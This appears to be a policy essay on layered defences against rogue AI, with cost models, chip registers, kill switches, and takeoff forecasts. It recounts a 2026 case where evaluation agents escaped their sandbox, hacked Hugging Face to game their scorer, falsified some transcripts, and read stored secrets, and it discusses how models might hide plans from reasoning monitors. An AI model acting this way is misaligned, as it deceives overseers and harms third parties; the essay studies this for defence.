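Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that some technologies help defenders more than attackers and that society should deliberately develop those faster. Examples include vaccines and air filtration against pandemics, more secure software and hardware, and tools that help people judge what is true online. Buterin favours defences that work without a central authority deciding who can be trusted, since someone could capture or abuse that authority.

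Bernardi and colleagues, citing Buterin, recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build and share defensive systems. A company's newest model could find and fix software flaws before weaker, widely available models can exploit them. This works only while defenders have the better models and use them promptly, and it assumes that the newest model is trustworthy.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin concluded that faster defence might not be enough if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. The essay proposes legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proves too weak, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare. This is close to MIRI's off switch, though the halt would be far shorter.

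### Human attackers and adaptive systems

Most of the examples in Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay involve people misusing AI. They recommend paying outsiders to report security flaws, hunting for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Some of these measures would also hinder a rogue AI, which would need to break into computers or buy materials as a criminal does. Other defences are poorly suited to a rogue AI. The threat of prison may deter a human attacker but gives an AI system no obvious reason to hold back. Removing a harmful AI from an executive role works only if the AI cannot resist.

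The cybersecurity precedent has a similar gap. Software tools have long found certain flaws faster than any person could, and Kapoor and Narayanan observe that defenders coped because they had the same tools and better access to the systems they were testing. A rogue agent inside an AI company could have that access too.

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan addressed rogue agents directly in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, after hundreds of OpenAI agents had reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they still deny that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would identify the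 specific harms it could do, starting with cyberattacks, and build defences against each. They also argue that the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's answer, however, is a form of prevention. They want more investment in AI control, meaning security measures that keep an agent within bounds even if its goals are wrong, and they expect extra money to achieve more there than in alignment research. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Both measures are meant to stop an agent from getting loose, though neither resembles a global halt.

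A list of specific harms also has to be complete enough. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, sees the central challenge as "superhuman strategies", ways of seeking power that people could not have come up with. Gruetzemacher's reliance on physical and mathematical limits partly addresses this, because a lock that disables a robot works whatever the robot was going to do, though such a lock doesn't help against a plan that needs no robots. Gruetzemacher's proposal also begins with a list of irreversible situations, which would leave out any that people have not imagined. Its examples assume that systems secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence, so an AI that found a flaw in the cryptography could keep the robots running.

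### Why governments have not done more

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They blame the procedure that has built up over decades in the United States, where many bodies can block a decision. They also blame the appeal of rules that mainly burden the companies creating the risk. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that people on both sides agreed on, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Gruetzemacher describes a similar failure outside AI, where researchers have worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe but no state has acted on the results.

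Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, since this would also help with every future technology. They also warn that if a country relies on nonproliferation and someone then discovers a much cheaper way to train models, the damage will be greater because the country lacks other defences. These are good reasons to want resilience, but they do not make it likely that a government will build it. MIRI's proposed halt faces the same difficulty, as Barnett and Scher admit, and it also needs rival powers to cooperate. Some resilience work can at least be done piece by piece. A charity could pay experts to find and fix flaws in hospital software this year without waiting for a legislature, and each hospital they helped would be somewhat safer even if no others were helped.

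By November 2026, the advocates of this view were describing it more broadly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organisation, STABL, and endorsed "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes alignment. They want resilience to become central to that portfolio, but grant that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

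## The case for funding every layer of defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want a broad portfolio of defences, which requires some way to decide how much each part should get. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues developed one for extinction risks in general. They conclude that a large enough budget should usually pay for prevention, response and resilience together, unless nothing useful can be done at one of those stages. MIRI and its critics could both accept this reasoning and still disagree about whether AI is an exception.

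### How the chances multiply

A risk has to get through three layers of defence before it kills everyone. Let c be the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let g be the probability that such a catastrophe gets past response and becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe gets past resilience and ends in extinction. The probability of extinction is then p = c × g × e.

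With the invented values c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.4, p is 0.04. Halving any one of the three lowers p to 0.02. Subtracting the same amount from each has unequal effects. Taking 0.1 off c lowers p to 0.02, while taking it off g gives 0.032 and taking it off e gives 0.03. The cut to c lowers p the most because c was the smallest, so 0.1 was half of it. A planner should therefore ask how many times the available money could halve each probability, and pay less attention to percentage points.

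A team that shut down an escaped rogue AI before it hurt anyone would lower c, because no catastrophe would have happened, although most people would call the team's work response.

### When a budget should be split

Suppose that every $10 million spent on prevention halves c and every $20 million spent on response halves g. A planner with $60 million could halve c six times, leaving one sixty-fourth of the risk. Moving $20 million to response would halve c four times and g once, leaving one thirty-second. If the cost of each halving stays constant like this, all the money should go to the cheapest layer, however large the budget.

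Halving c or g usually costs more each time, because people deal with the easy problems first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their case for splitting effort on this. They don't specify how fast costs rise, but invented curves can illustrate the argument. Suppose spending x on prevention makes c proportional to 1/(1+x), and spending y on response makes g proportional to 1/√(1+y). The first halving of c then costs 1 unit of money, the second 2 and the third 4. The first halving of g costs 3 units and the second 12.

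The planner divides a budget B between prevention (x) and response (y), so x + y = B, and wants to maximize (1+x)√(1+y). At the best split, a little extra money would lower the risk by the same proportion whichever layer received it. This happens when 1 + x = 2(1 + y), which gives y = (B − 1)/3. A budget of 10 therefore puts 7 into prevention and 3 into response. If the budget is below 1, the formula gives a negative y, so everything should go to prevention.

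| Budget | Prevention | Response | Risk left by the best split | Risk left by prevention alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 67 | 33 | 0.25% | 1.0% |

When the budget is just above the threshold, splitting it between prevention and response makes almost no difference. With a budget of 100, splitting leaves a quarter of the risk that prevention alone would leave. The share for response approaches one third as the budget grows, but that figure depends on the assumed curves, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

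The budget in this calculation is everyone's combined spending on the risk, so a single charity shouldn't copy the 7 to 3 split in its own grants. If other funders had already put 7 units into prevention and nothing into response, one more unit of prevention would lower the risk by 11 percent and one unit of response would lower it by 29 percent. A charity with one unit to give should then put all of it into response.

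### The asteroid exception

The argument for splitting assumes that money can improve every layer. That assumption fails for the large asteroid described earlier, because nobody can act between the impact and the global damage. In the model, g is close to 1 and no amount of money would lower it much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on "futile responses" here and divide the money between prevention and resilience.

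MIRI's view of superintelligence is a more extreme version of this case. If nobody could stop a superintelligence or hide from it, e would be as hard to lower as g, and only prevention would be worth funding. Someone can therefore accept the three-layer model and still agree with MIRI.

The exception applies only if g is hard to lower as well as high. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that a probability near 100 percent may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. That is true of asteroids, but g can also be high because nobody has tried to lower it, and in that case their own point about easy problems implies that the first improvements should be easy to make. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that US officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system. This is partly because it is unclear who has the legal authority,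 which a legislature could settle. An AI that can copy itself elsewhere faster than anyone can issue an order is a much harder problem, and Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug would probably not work against it.

On the invented curves, with a budget of 10, shifting 3 units from prevention to response makes c 37.5 percent higher, so the shift is worthwhile only if it lowers g by more than 27 percent. Suppose response could never stop more than one crisis in ten, but the first spending on it lowered g as much as before. The best plan would then spend about 0.24 of the 10 units on response and the rest on prevention. Someone who agrees with MIRI about nine crises in ten could therefore still fund a small response programme, though not a large one. A single value of g also averages over fast and slow crises, and spending may affect the two very differently.

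### What kind of risk a self-improving AI is

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also sort risks by how the damage grows. An asteroid is a "large" risk, because the damage is global before anyone can react. A "leverage" risk grows enormously in a few steps, as when a small number of people can start a nuclear war through a chain of command. A "cascading" risk, such as an epidemic, grows in many moderate steps. They class a rapidly self-improving AI as a leverage risk if a single algorithmic advance sets it off, but say it could instead be a rapid cascade. In both cases the damage grows in steps, so the classification leaves some room for response.

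Defenders have few chances to intervene against a leverage risk, but blocking even one step would prevent much of its growth, so they have to identify the steps in advance and concentrate on them. For a rogue AI, one such step might be the move from its developer's computers to outside data centres. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. If AI is a leverage risk, automatic limits at a few of these points would probably be more useful than a large emergency team that arrives after the AI has spread.

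A cascade usually gives defenders more opportunities, and an early response to exponential growth achieves far more than a late one. Suppose a rogue agent starts with 10 copies and their number doubles every four hours. The prepared government in the earlier example needed 20 hours to carry out a shutdown, by which time there would be 320 copies. The unprepared government needed 72 hours, by which time there would be about 2.6 million. If limits on renting servers slowed the doubling to once every eight hours, the unprepared government would face only 5,120 copies.

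Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that a cascade can still get past a response if it hampers cooperation, doesn't look like a danger, or moves too fast. A capable rogue AI could do all three. It could forge messages between agencies, behave normally while people were watching, and spread before officials could coordinate. Classifying it as a cascade therefore doesn't show that a response would succeed.

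In 2020, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classified the origin of this risk as "unseen", meaning that its creators do not know of the danger, because nobody knew of a machine learning algorithm that could behave in this way. That classification now looks dated. Since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, developers can hardly be unaware that their agents may break out. The risk now fits better in the researchers' category of accidents, which people foresee but do not intend. For accidents, the researchers recommend failsafe designs, legally binding safety rules and, in some cases, giving up an accident-prone technology for a safer one. MIRI's proposed halt is an extreme form of that last measure.

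### Measures that serve prevention and response

Some measures strengthen two layers at once. A measure that cuts both c and g by 20 percent lowers the risk by 36 percent, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It would reduce the risk more than an equally expensive measure that cut c alone by 30 percent, even though the second measure would be better at prevention.

A register of AI chips is the clearest example. Authorities must know where AI hardware is both to inspect it and to shut it down, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material. It also notes that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so registration would have to begin in only a few places.

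A register only records where chips are supposed to be, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a way to check where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so if the response arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away. More servers can narrow the area. If many chips stopped responding at once, the authorities would know something was wrong.

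*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a software version of this system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for a more demanding version, with an always-on, tamper-resistant check that stops a chip from working unless it can prove its location. Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking built into secure hardware their lowest readiness rating, reserved for ideas without a working prototype, and gave their highest to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. A basic register could therefore start well before the more ambitious version, and both works warn that tracking will get harder as untracked chips spread.

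The register would probably help prevention more than response. Colgan and colleagues observe that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Unregistered older chips are a weakness for both purposes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* raises the concern that developers might use them to add computing power to an illegal training run, but a rogue AI could also run on them.

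The power to shut down a data centre also serves both layers, as MIRI's off switch would. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of Britain's House of Lords have called for such emergency powers. The "Last-minute Wake-up" plan that Barnett and colleagues describe, like the staged halt described earlier, starts with an emergency response and then limits computing, so governments would need many of the same tools for both.

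*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging a data centre from its main and backup power as highly feasible within a year. The purpose is to let an operator show other countries that its chips are idle, so the operator can be expected to cooperate. Colgan and colleagues instead consider cases in which nobody at the company can or will act. They found two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after the grid connection was cut. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. A shutdown law without practical preparation might deter a company that fears the courts, but it would do much less against an AI running on a backup generator.

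Other measures are harder to assign to a layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts measures that make a shock less likely as part of resilience, though they would lower c in the three-layer model. Stix and colleagues include stringent monitoring, emergency plans and testing before deployment in their own version of defence in depth for AI. Monitoring can show a developer that a model is unsafe to release, and can also warn of danger after release.

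### Whether the earlier layers deserve more

Halving any of the three probabilities has the same effect on extinction, but not on smaller disasters. With the values used at the start, the results are:

| Change | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Halve c (prevention) | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Halve g (response) | 20% | 5% | 2% |
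| Halve e (resilience) | 20% | 10% | 2% |

If the three changes cost the same, anyone who also cares about disasters that humanity would survive should choose prevention first, then response, then resilience. *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* (Grilo 2024) reaches the same order with a more contentious argument. Grilo assumes that saving a life matters more for the long-term future when fewer people are left, but that as catastrophes get more severe, their probability falls faster than the value of each life rises. Using Grilo's estimate of extinction risk, the expected value of saving lives in years that leave only a thousandth of the population is about 11.5 percent of its value in normal times. Since the earlier layers deal with milder and more frequent disasters, Grilo suspects that they should get more money.

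Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that the 2020 paper was only about extinction, and agreed that society should lean towards response and "especially prevention". But he objected to Grilo's assumption that population losses follow a power law, a curve on which larger events become rarer at a steady rate, because this makes extinction almost impossible from the start. Some very large events are more common than such a curve predicts because they have a cause that smaller events lack, and Cotton-Barratt thinks a powerful new technology could be such a cause. Grilo answered that the deadliest wars on record are rarer than a power law predicts. But past wars are poor evidence about a technology that did not exist at the time, so the argument for leaning towards prevention is safer if it rests on the table above, which doesn't assume a power law.

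Even if the earlier layers are preferable, how much each layer should get still depends on what it costs to halve the risk there. On a forum page about the paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, one reader argued that people who work on such risks neglect response and resilience compared with prevention. If that is right, halving the risk may be cheaper in those two layers.

Restricting the model to extinction is also a problem for AI in particular because, as Gruetzemacher notes, an irreversible loss of control might leave people alive but permanently marginalised. That outcome would count as a success under the three-layer formula. Someone who considers it nearly as bad as extinction would have to redefine e as the chance that people never regain control, and stored food would do little to lower that chance.

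### When the layers affect one another

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out interactions between layers. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic, for example, could strengthen response but weaken resilience by slowing research on a treatment. The multiplication is still correct, because g applies only to catastrophes that have got past prevention. But a change that halves c might also raise g, in which case it would not halve the risk.

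This could easily happen with AI. Imagine 100 dangerous systems, 90 of them clumsy and 10 good at deceiving people. Prevention stops 81 of the clumsy ones and 2 of the deceptive ones, so 17 get through. Response fails against a tenth of the clumsy systems and nine tenths of the deceptive ones, so about 8 of the 17 cause a global catastrophe. That makes g about 48 percent. A planner who tested the response team on a random sample of all 100 systems would expect 18 percent.

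Suppose that better testing stops every clumsy system. Then 8 systems get through, fewer than half as many as before, but all of them are deceptive and about 7 cause a global catastrophe. Prevention has more than halved c but reduced the overall risk by only a ninth. Defenders would have gained more from a method that caught deceptive systems at either stage.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) studied the same problem within alignment research. Ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same circumstances, in which case nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the cheap ones, such as training a model on human ratings, share almost all their weaknesses.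 They recommend prioritising techniques that fail in different circumstances, often even when those techniques are less reliable individually.

This favours response measures that still work when an AI has fooled its testers. A physical power switch could be one, since using it does not require understanding the model, but someone must still decide to use it. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive, persuade or coerce the people who would give the order. An AI that is good at deception could therefore defeat both the pre-release tests and the switch.

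Layers can also help one another. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials should resort to a drastic containment measure once the AI has done roughly as much damage as the measure would do. Suppose an AI has caused $10 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and shutting down the affected networks would cost $160 billion. Under this rule, officials would wait four days. If backup systems reduced the cost of the shutdown to $40 billion, they would wait two. Spending on resilience would therefore make the response faster, and anyone who costed each layer separately would miss that benefit. Layers can also interact through politics, if readiness changes how much support there is for prevention.

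A disaster with no connection to AI could weaken all the layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on an airport runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Similarly, a war between major powers over something other than AI could end the cooperation that inspections and international shutdowns depend on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether extra money does more good against a specific risk or against weaknesses of this kind, so some of the budget might be best spent outside AI policy.

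## Evidence on whether defenders would have time to act

The three-layer model uses one probability, g, that response fails, although response should work far better against a slow crisis than a fast one. Modeling fast and slow crises separately requires an estimate of w, the share of dangerous AI crises that would be fast. MIRI's argument implies that w is close to 1 for the crises that matter most. Response looks more worthwhile if w is lower.

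The share of crises that are fast, w, depends on which AI systems cause the crises and how much time each kind would leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems far more capable than people cause 40 percent of crises, and that 80 percent of those are fast. Systems like today's cause the other 60 percent, and only 10 percent of those are fast. Then w = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. If quicker progress in AI raised the share caused by the more capable systems to 60 percent, w would be 0.52. If that share stayed at 40 percent but better detection reduced the proportion of those crises that are fast to 60 percent, w would be 0.30.

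Several companies have now seen current AI systems escape their control, but for much more capable systems there are only forecasts and arguments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent should have been isolated from the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in software on OpenAI's network, then used login details that people had left exposed online. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and they spent six days at OpenAI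 studying the records.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

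| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and replaced it |
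| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had just restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Gained deeper control of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the evaluation |
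| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses AI to sort real threats from routine alerts, flagged the intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies made contact.

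Luck may have helped the defenders. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended at the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, and they do not know why. The attack weakened considerably a day before Hugging Face shut it out, though the remaining agents still copied private source code early on 13 July.

The agents also worked at a pace that people could follow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from between 9 and 13 July, according to its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of fewer than three a minute. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Even so, the defenders had a lot of evidence to interpret. They first tried to analyse it with Anthropic's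 models, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. They then switched to an openly available Chinese model on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

### What the break-in implies for stronger systems

The incident is evidence that few crises caused by present systems would unfold quickly. OpenAI's agents had access to the internet for more than eleven days before anyone at the company began to stop them, and neither company has reported any irreversible harm. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and those incidents were not catastrophic either.

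The fact that people eventually caught a group of careless agents is much weaker evidence about stronger systems. Someone who expects a superintelligence to leave no time for a response and someone who expects it to leave months would both have predicted this outcome, so it gives neither much reason to change their mind.

The agents were careless because they were little concerned with the people who might stop them. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents that planned to falsify their records always aimed to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling humans. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud service in a test mode that only simulates the result. A system trying to stay in operation would have had reason to hide from staff and keep copies of itself elsewhere. The investigation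 did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The record of known incidents is also biased, because it contains only those that somebody noticed. A more capable system that had left its developer's network and hidden the evidence would not appear in the table above. A long series of clumsy, detected escapes could therefore make AI crises look slower than they are.

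Some details of the July case are worrying even for present systems. OpenAI received its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the tool that had raised the alert. The agents don't appear to have used these secrets to stop OpenAI's security staff from monitoring them, but a system trying to do so would have had the opportunity.

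Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI had stopped all work with the main model's family by 23 July, then found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Part of the delay was presumably because staff widened the shutdown as they learned more. But OpenAI owned the models, knew where its computers were and needed nobody's permission, so few shutdowns would be easier. A government that had to find copies on other people's machines would probably need more time.

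### Estimates of takeoff speed

"Takeoff" is forecasters' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a short takeoff, people would have less experience with weak systems before strong ones arrived, and more of the crises they faced would involve strong systems.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff between three milestones. The first is the "automated coder", which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third is superintelligence, and the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also forecasts when it will arrive.

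Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, uses a simple calculation to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as productive, that the gain (the productivity multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a multiple of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But if AI now speeds up engineers by only 4 percent, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives more than three and a half years. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's overall median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's later forecasts are slightly earlier still.

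The group now expects a somewhat slower takeoff than its earlier model predicted. That model assumed that a company would benefit from a better algorithm immediately, whereas the new one includes the time needed to train an AI system with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the results, in different directions. Eli Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and on the wider economy.

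Another forecaster, Brendan, adjusts both ends of the range. In a quarter of the simulations, the step from automated coding to top-expert AI must take at least six months, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. Brendan also sets a maximum takeoff length of ten, five or two years, or no maximum, with equal probability, so half the simulated takeoffs cannot exceed five years. These choices allow for takeoffs of a few months or several years, a wide range for anyone planning a response. All the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so takeoff would take longer if a government slowed development.

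Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, expects dangerous systems sooner. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of his November 2026 lecture in Toronto, where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military.

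Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Christiano also sees a one in three chance that, if nothing slows development, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires such a system and both figures apply to the same circumstances, a takeover would follow in about three out of ten cases where the system exists. This inference is rough because the 10 percent may allow for a slowdown. It also does not give a value for w, since in the other seven cases the system might be safe, or people might have stopped it.

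The AI Futures Project and Christiano, the sources of the forecasts above, expect much faster change than Kapoor and Narayanan do. Neither is a neutral sample of expert opinion, and a planner who relied only on their forecasts would probably put too much weight on a short takeoff.

### From rapid progress to a rapid crisis

Even a reliable forecast of takeoff would not be enough to predict how long a crisis would last. For example, AI inside a company might go from expert level to superintelligence in four months, but then need another six months to gain control of enough factories and weapons to do without people. Defenders who recognised the attempt at its start would have six months to respond. But if companies and armies had already put the AI in charge of those factories and weapons over the previous ten years, the attempt might take only a few hours.

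In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, AI improves very quickly but takeover comes late. Lifland discusses the reasons for the delay in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Such a delay would help defenders only if they knew that something was wrong, since an AI could use the time to win people's trust.

Patel reports that in Christiano's view even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, its lack of experience in the outside world would not slow it down much, and defenders would probably have little time to act once a system was that capable. Kapoor and Narayanan would doubt this, since they expect AI to gain power only as fast as institutions adopt it. No experiment has tested either claim with a superhuman system, and the 80 percent at the start of this section is an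 invented value for this unknown.

An AI could also slow down the defenders, which would have the same effect as a faster crisis. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a November lecture in which Christiano said that such a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI was the problem or whether officials or technology companies were abusing their power.

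In the earlier example, a prepared government needed 6 hours to confirm an escape, 2 to authorise a shutdown and 12 to carry it out. If disputes about what was happening tripled the time for confirmation and authorisation, the total would rise from 20 hours to 36. A crisis with a 30-hour response window would then count as fast, even though the AI acted no sooner.

### Detection and the response window

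Defenders can use only the part of the response window left after they notice and understand the first sign of a crisis. For example, an AI might prepare in secret for 30 days and then need one hour to put itself beyond defenders' reach. They would have four weeks to respond if they found it on the second day, but only an hour if they didn't notice it until it acted.

In the July case, nearly all the delay came before the alert. OpenAI's agents first regained access to the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about eleven and a half days before the alert on 19 July. The reaction then took five and a half hours, or 2 percent of the total time. Halving the time to notice would have saved almost six days, compared with less than three hours from halving the reaction time.

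Better sensors alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI had already had chances to notice. The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June linked it to agents using a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the failure on 4 July, the incident response leads did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is now writing a list of warning signs that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Its agents had shown both by the end of May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

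OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It wants an alert to reach staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it reached this conclusion.

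The method works only while models reveal their plans in their written reasoning. If a more capable model could plan an escape without writing the plan down, the monitor could check only the model's actions, and any alert would probably come later.

Records of an AI's actions may also become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts in the study, though only in small and obvious tests. The researchers could recognise these fakes but warn that they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The accounts conflict unless they refer to different records, and the difference matters because defenders cannot respond to an action that never reaches their logs.

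### What would change the weight on fast scenarios

Some future observations would be better evidence than another break-in like July's.

| Observation | Effect on w | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hide from human staff, and investigators find out only long afterwards | Raises it | Defenders would have lost most of the response window |
| A rogue deployment keeps running for weeks despite its developer's determined efforts to stop it | Raises it | Detection would no longer be enough to regain control |
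| AI goes from automated coding to top-expert ability within a few months | Raises it | Strong systems would cause more of the crises |
| Models stop revealing their plans in written reasoning, and no other monitoring replaces it | Raises it | Fewer crises would give an early sign |
| Monitors reliably catch capable test agents that have instructions to hide | Lowers it | Defenders could see trouble earlier, even from a system that avoids them |
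| Several companies and governments complete an unannounced shutdown exercise within hours | Lowers it | More crises would last longer than the response |
| Much stronger models keep failing in ways that people notice and correct | Lowers it slightly | Strong systems might also be clumsy, though the best-hidden failures would be missing |

Tests with agents instructed to hide are probably the most informative of these that can be arranged in advance. They come closest to a situation in which an AI treats its overseers as opponents, which July's agents did not do. A poor result would be stronger evidence than a good one, because a monitor that misses today's models would probably miss better ones, while a monitor that catches today's models might still fail against a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better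 security controls alone to prevent incidents like July's as agents become more capable. More break-ins are therefore likely, and those by agents that don't try to avoid people should change w very little.

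## Dividing a budget when the speed is disputed

Governments and funders have to spend money before anyone can measure w, the share of dangerous AI crises that would be fast. A model with two scenarios can still show how the best division of the budget depends on w. The model's only disputed number is q, the planner's estimate of w, and all the other numbers are invented.

### Two scenarios and ten units of money

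With probability q the crisis is fast, and response does nothing. Otherwise the crisis is slow, and response works. The planner has 10 units of money and spends x on prevention and y on response, so x + y = 10. Prevention divides the risk by 1 + x in both scenarios, while response divides only the slow part by 1 + y. The risk that remains is

R = [q + (1 − q)/(1 + y)] / (1 + x).

R is 1 when nothing is spent, so it measures the share of the original risk that remains. Response has the same curve as prevention here, which is more favorable to it than the flatter curve in the three-layer example.

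Replacing x with 10 − y gives R = (1 + qy) / [(1 + y)(11 − y)]. R is lowest where moving a little money either way makes no difference, and setting the derivative to zero gives

qy² + 2y + 11q − 10 = 0, or y = [√(1 + 10q − 11q²) − 1] / q.

If q is zero, the equation reduces to 2y = 10.

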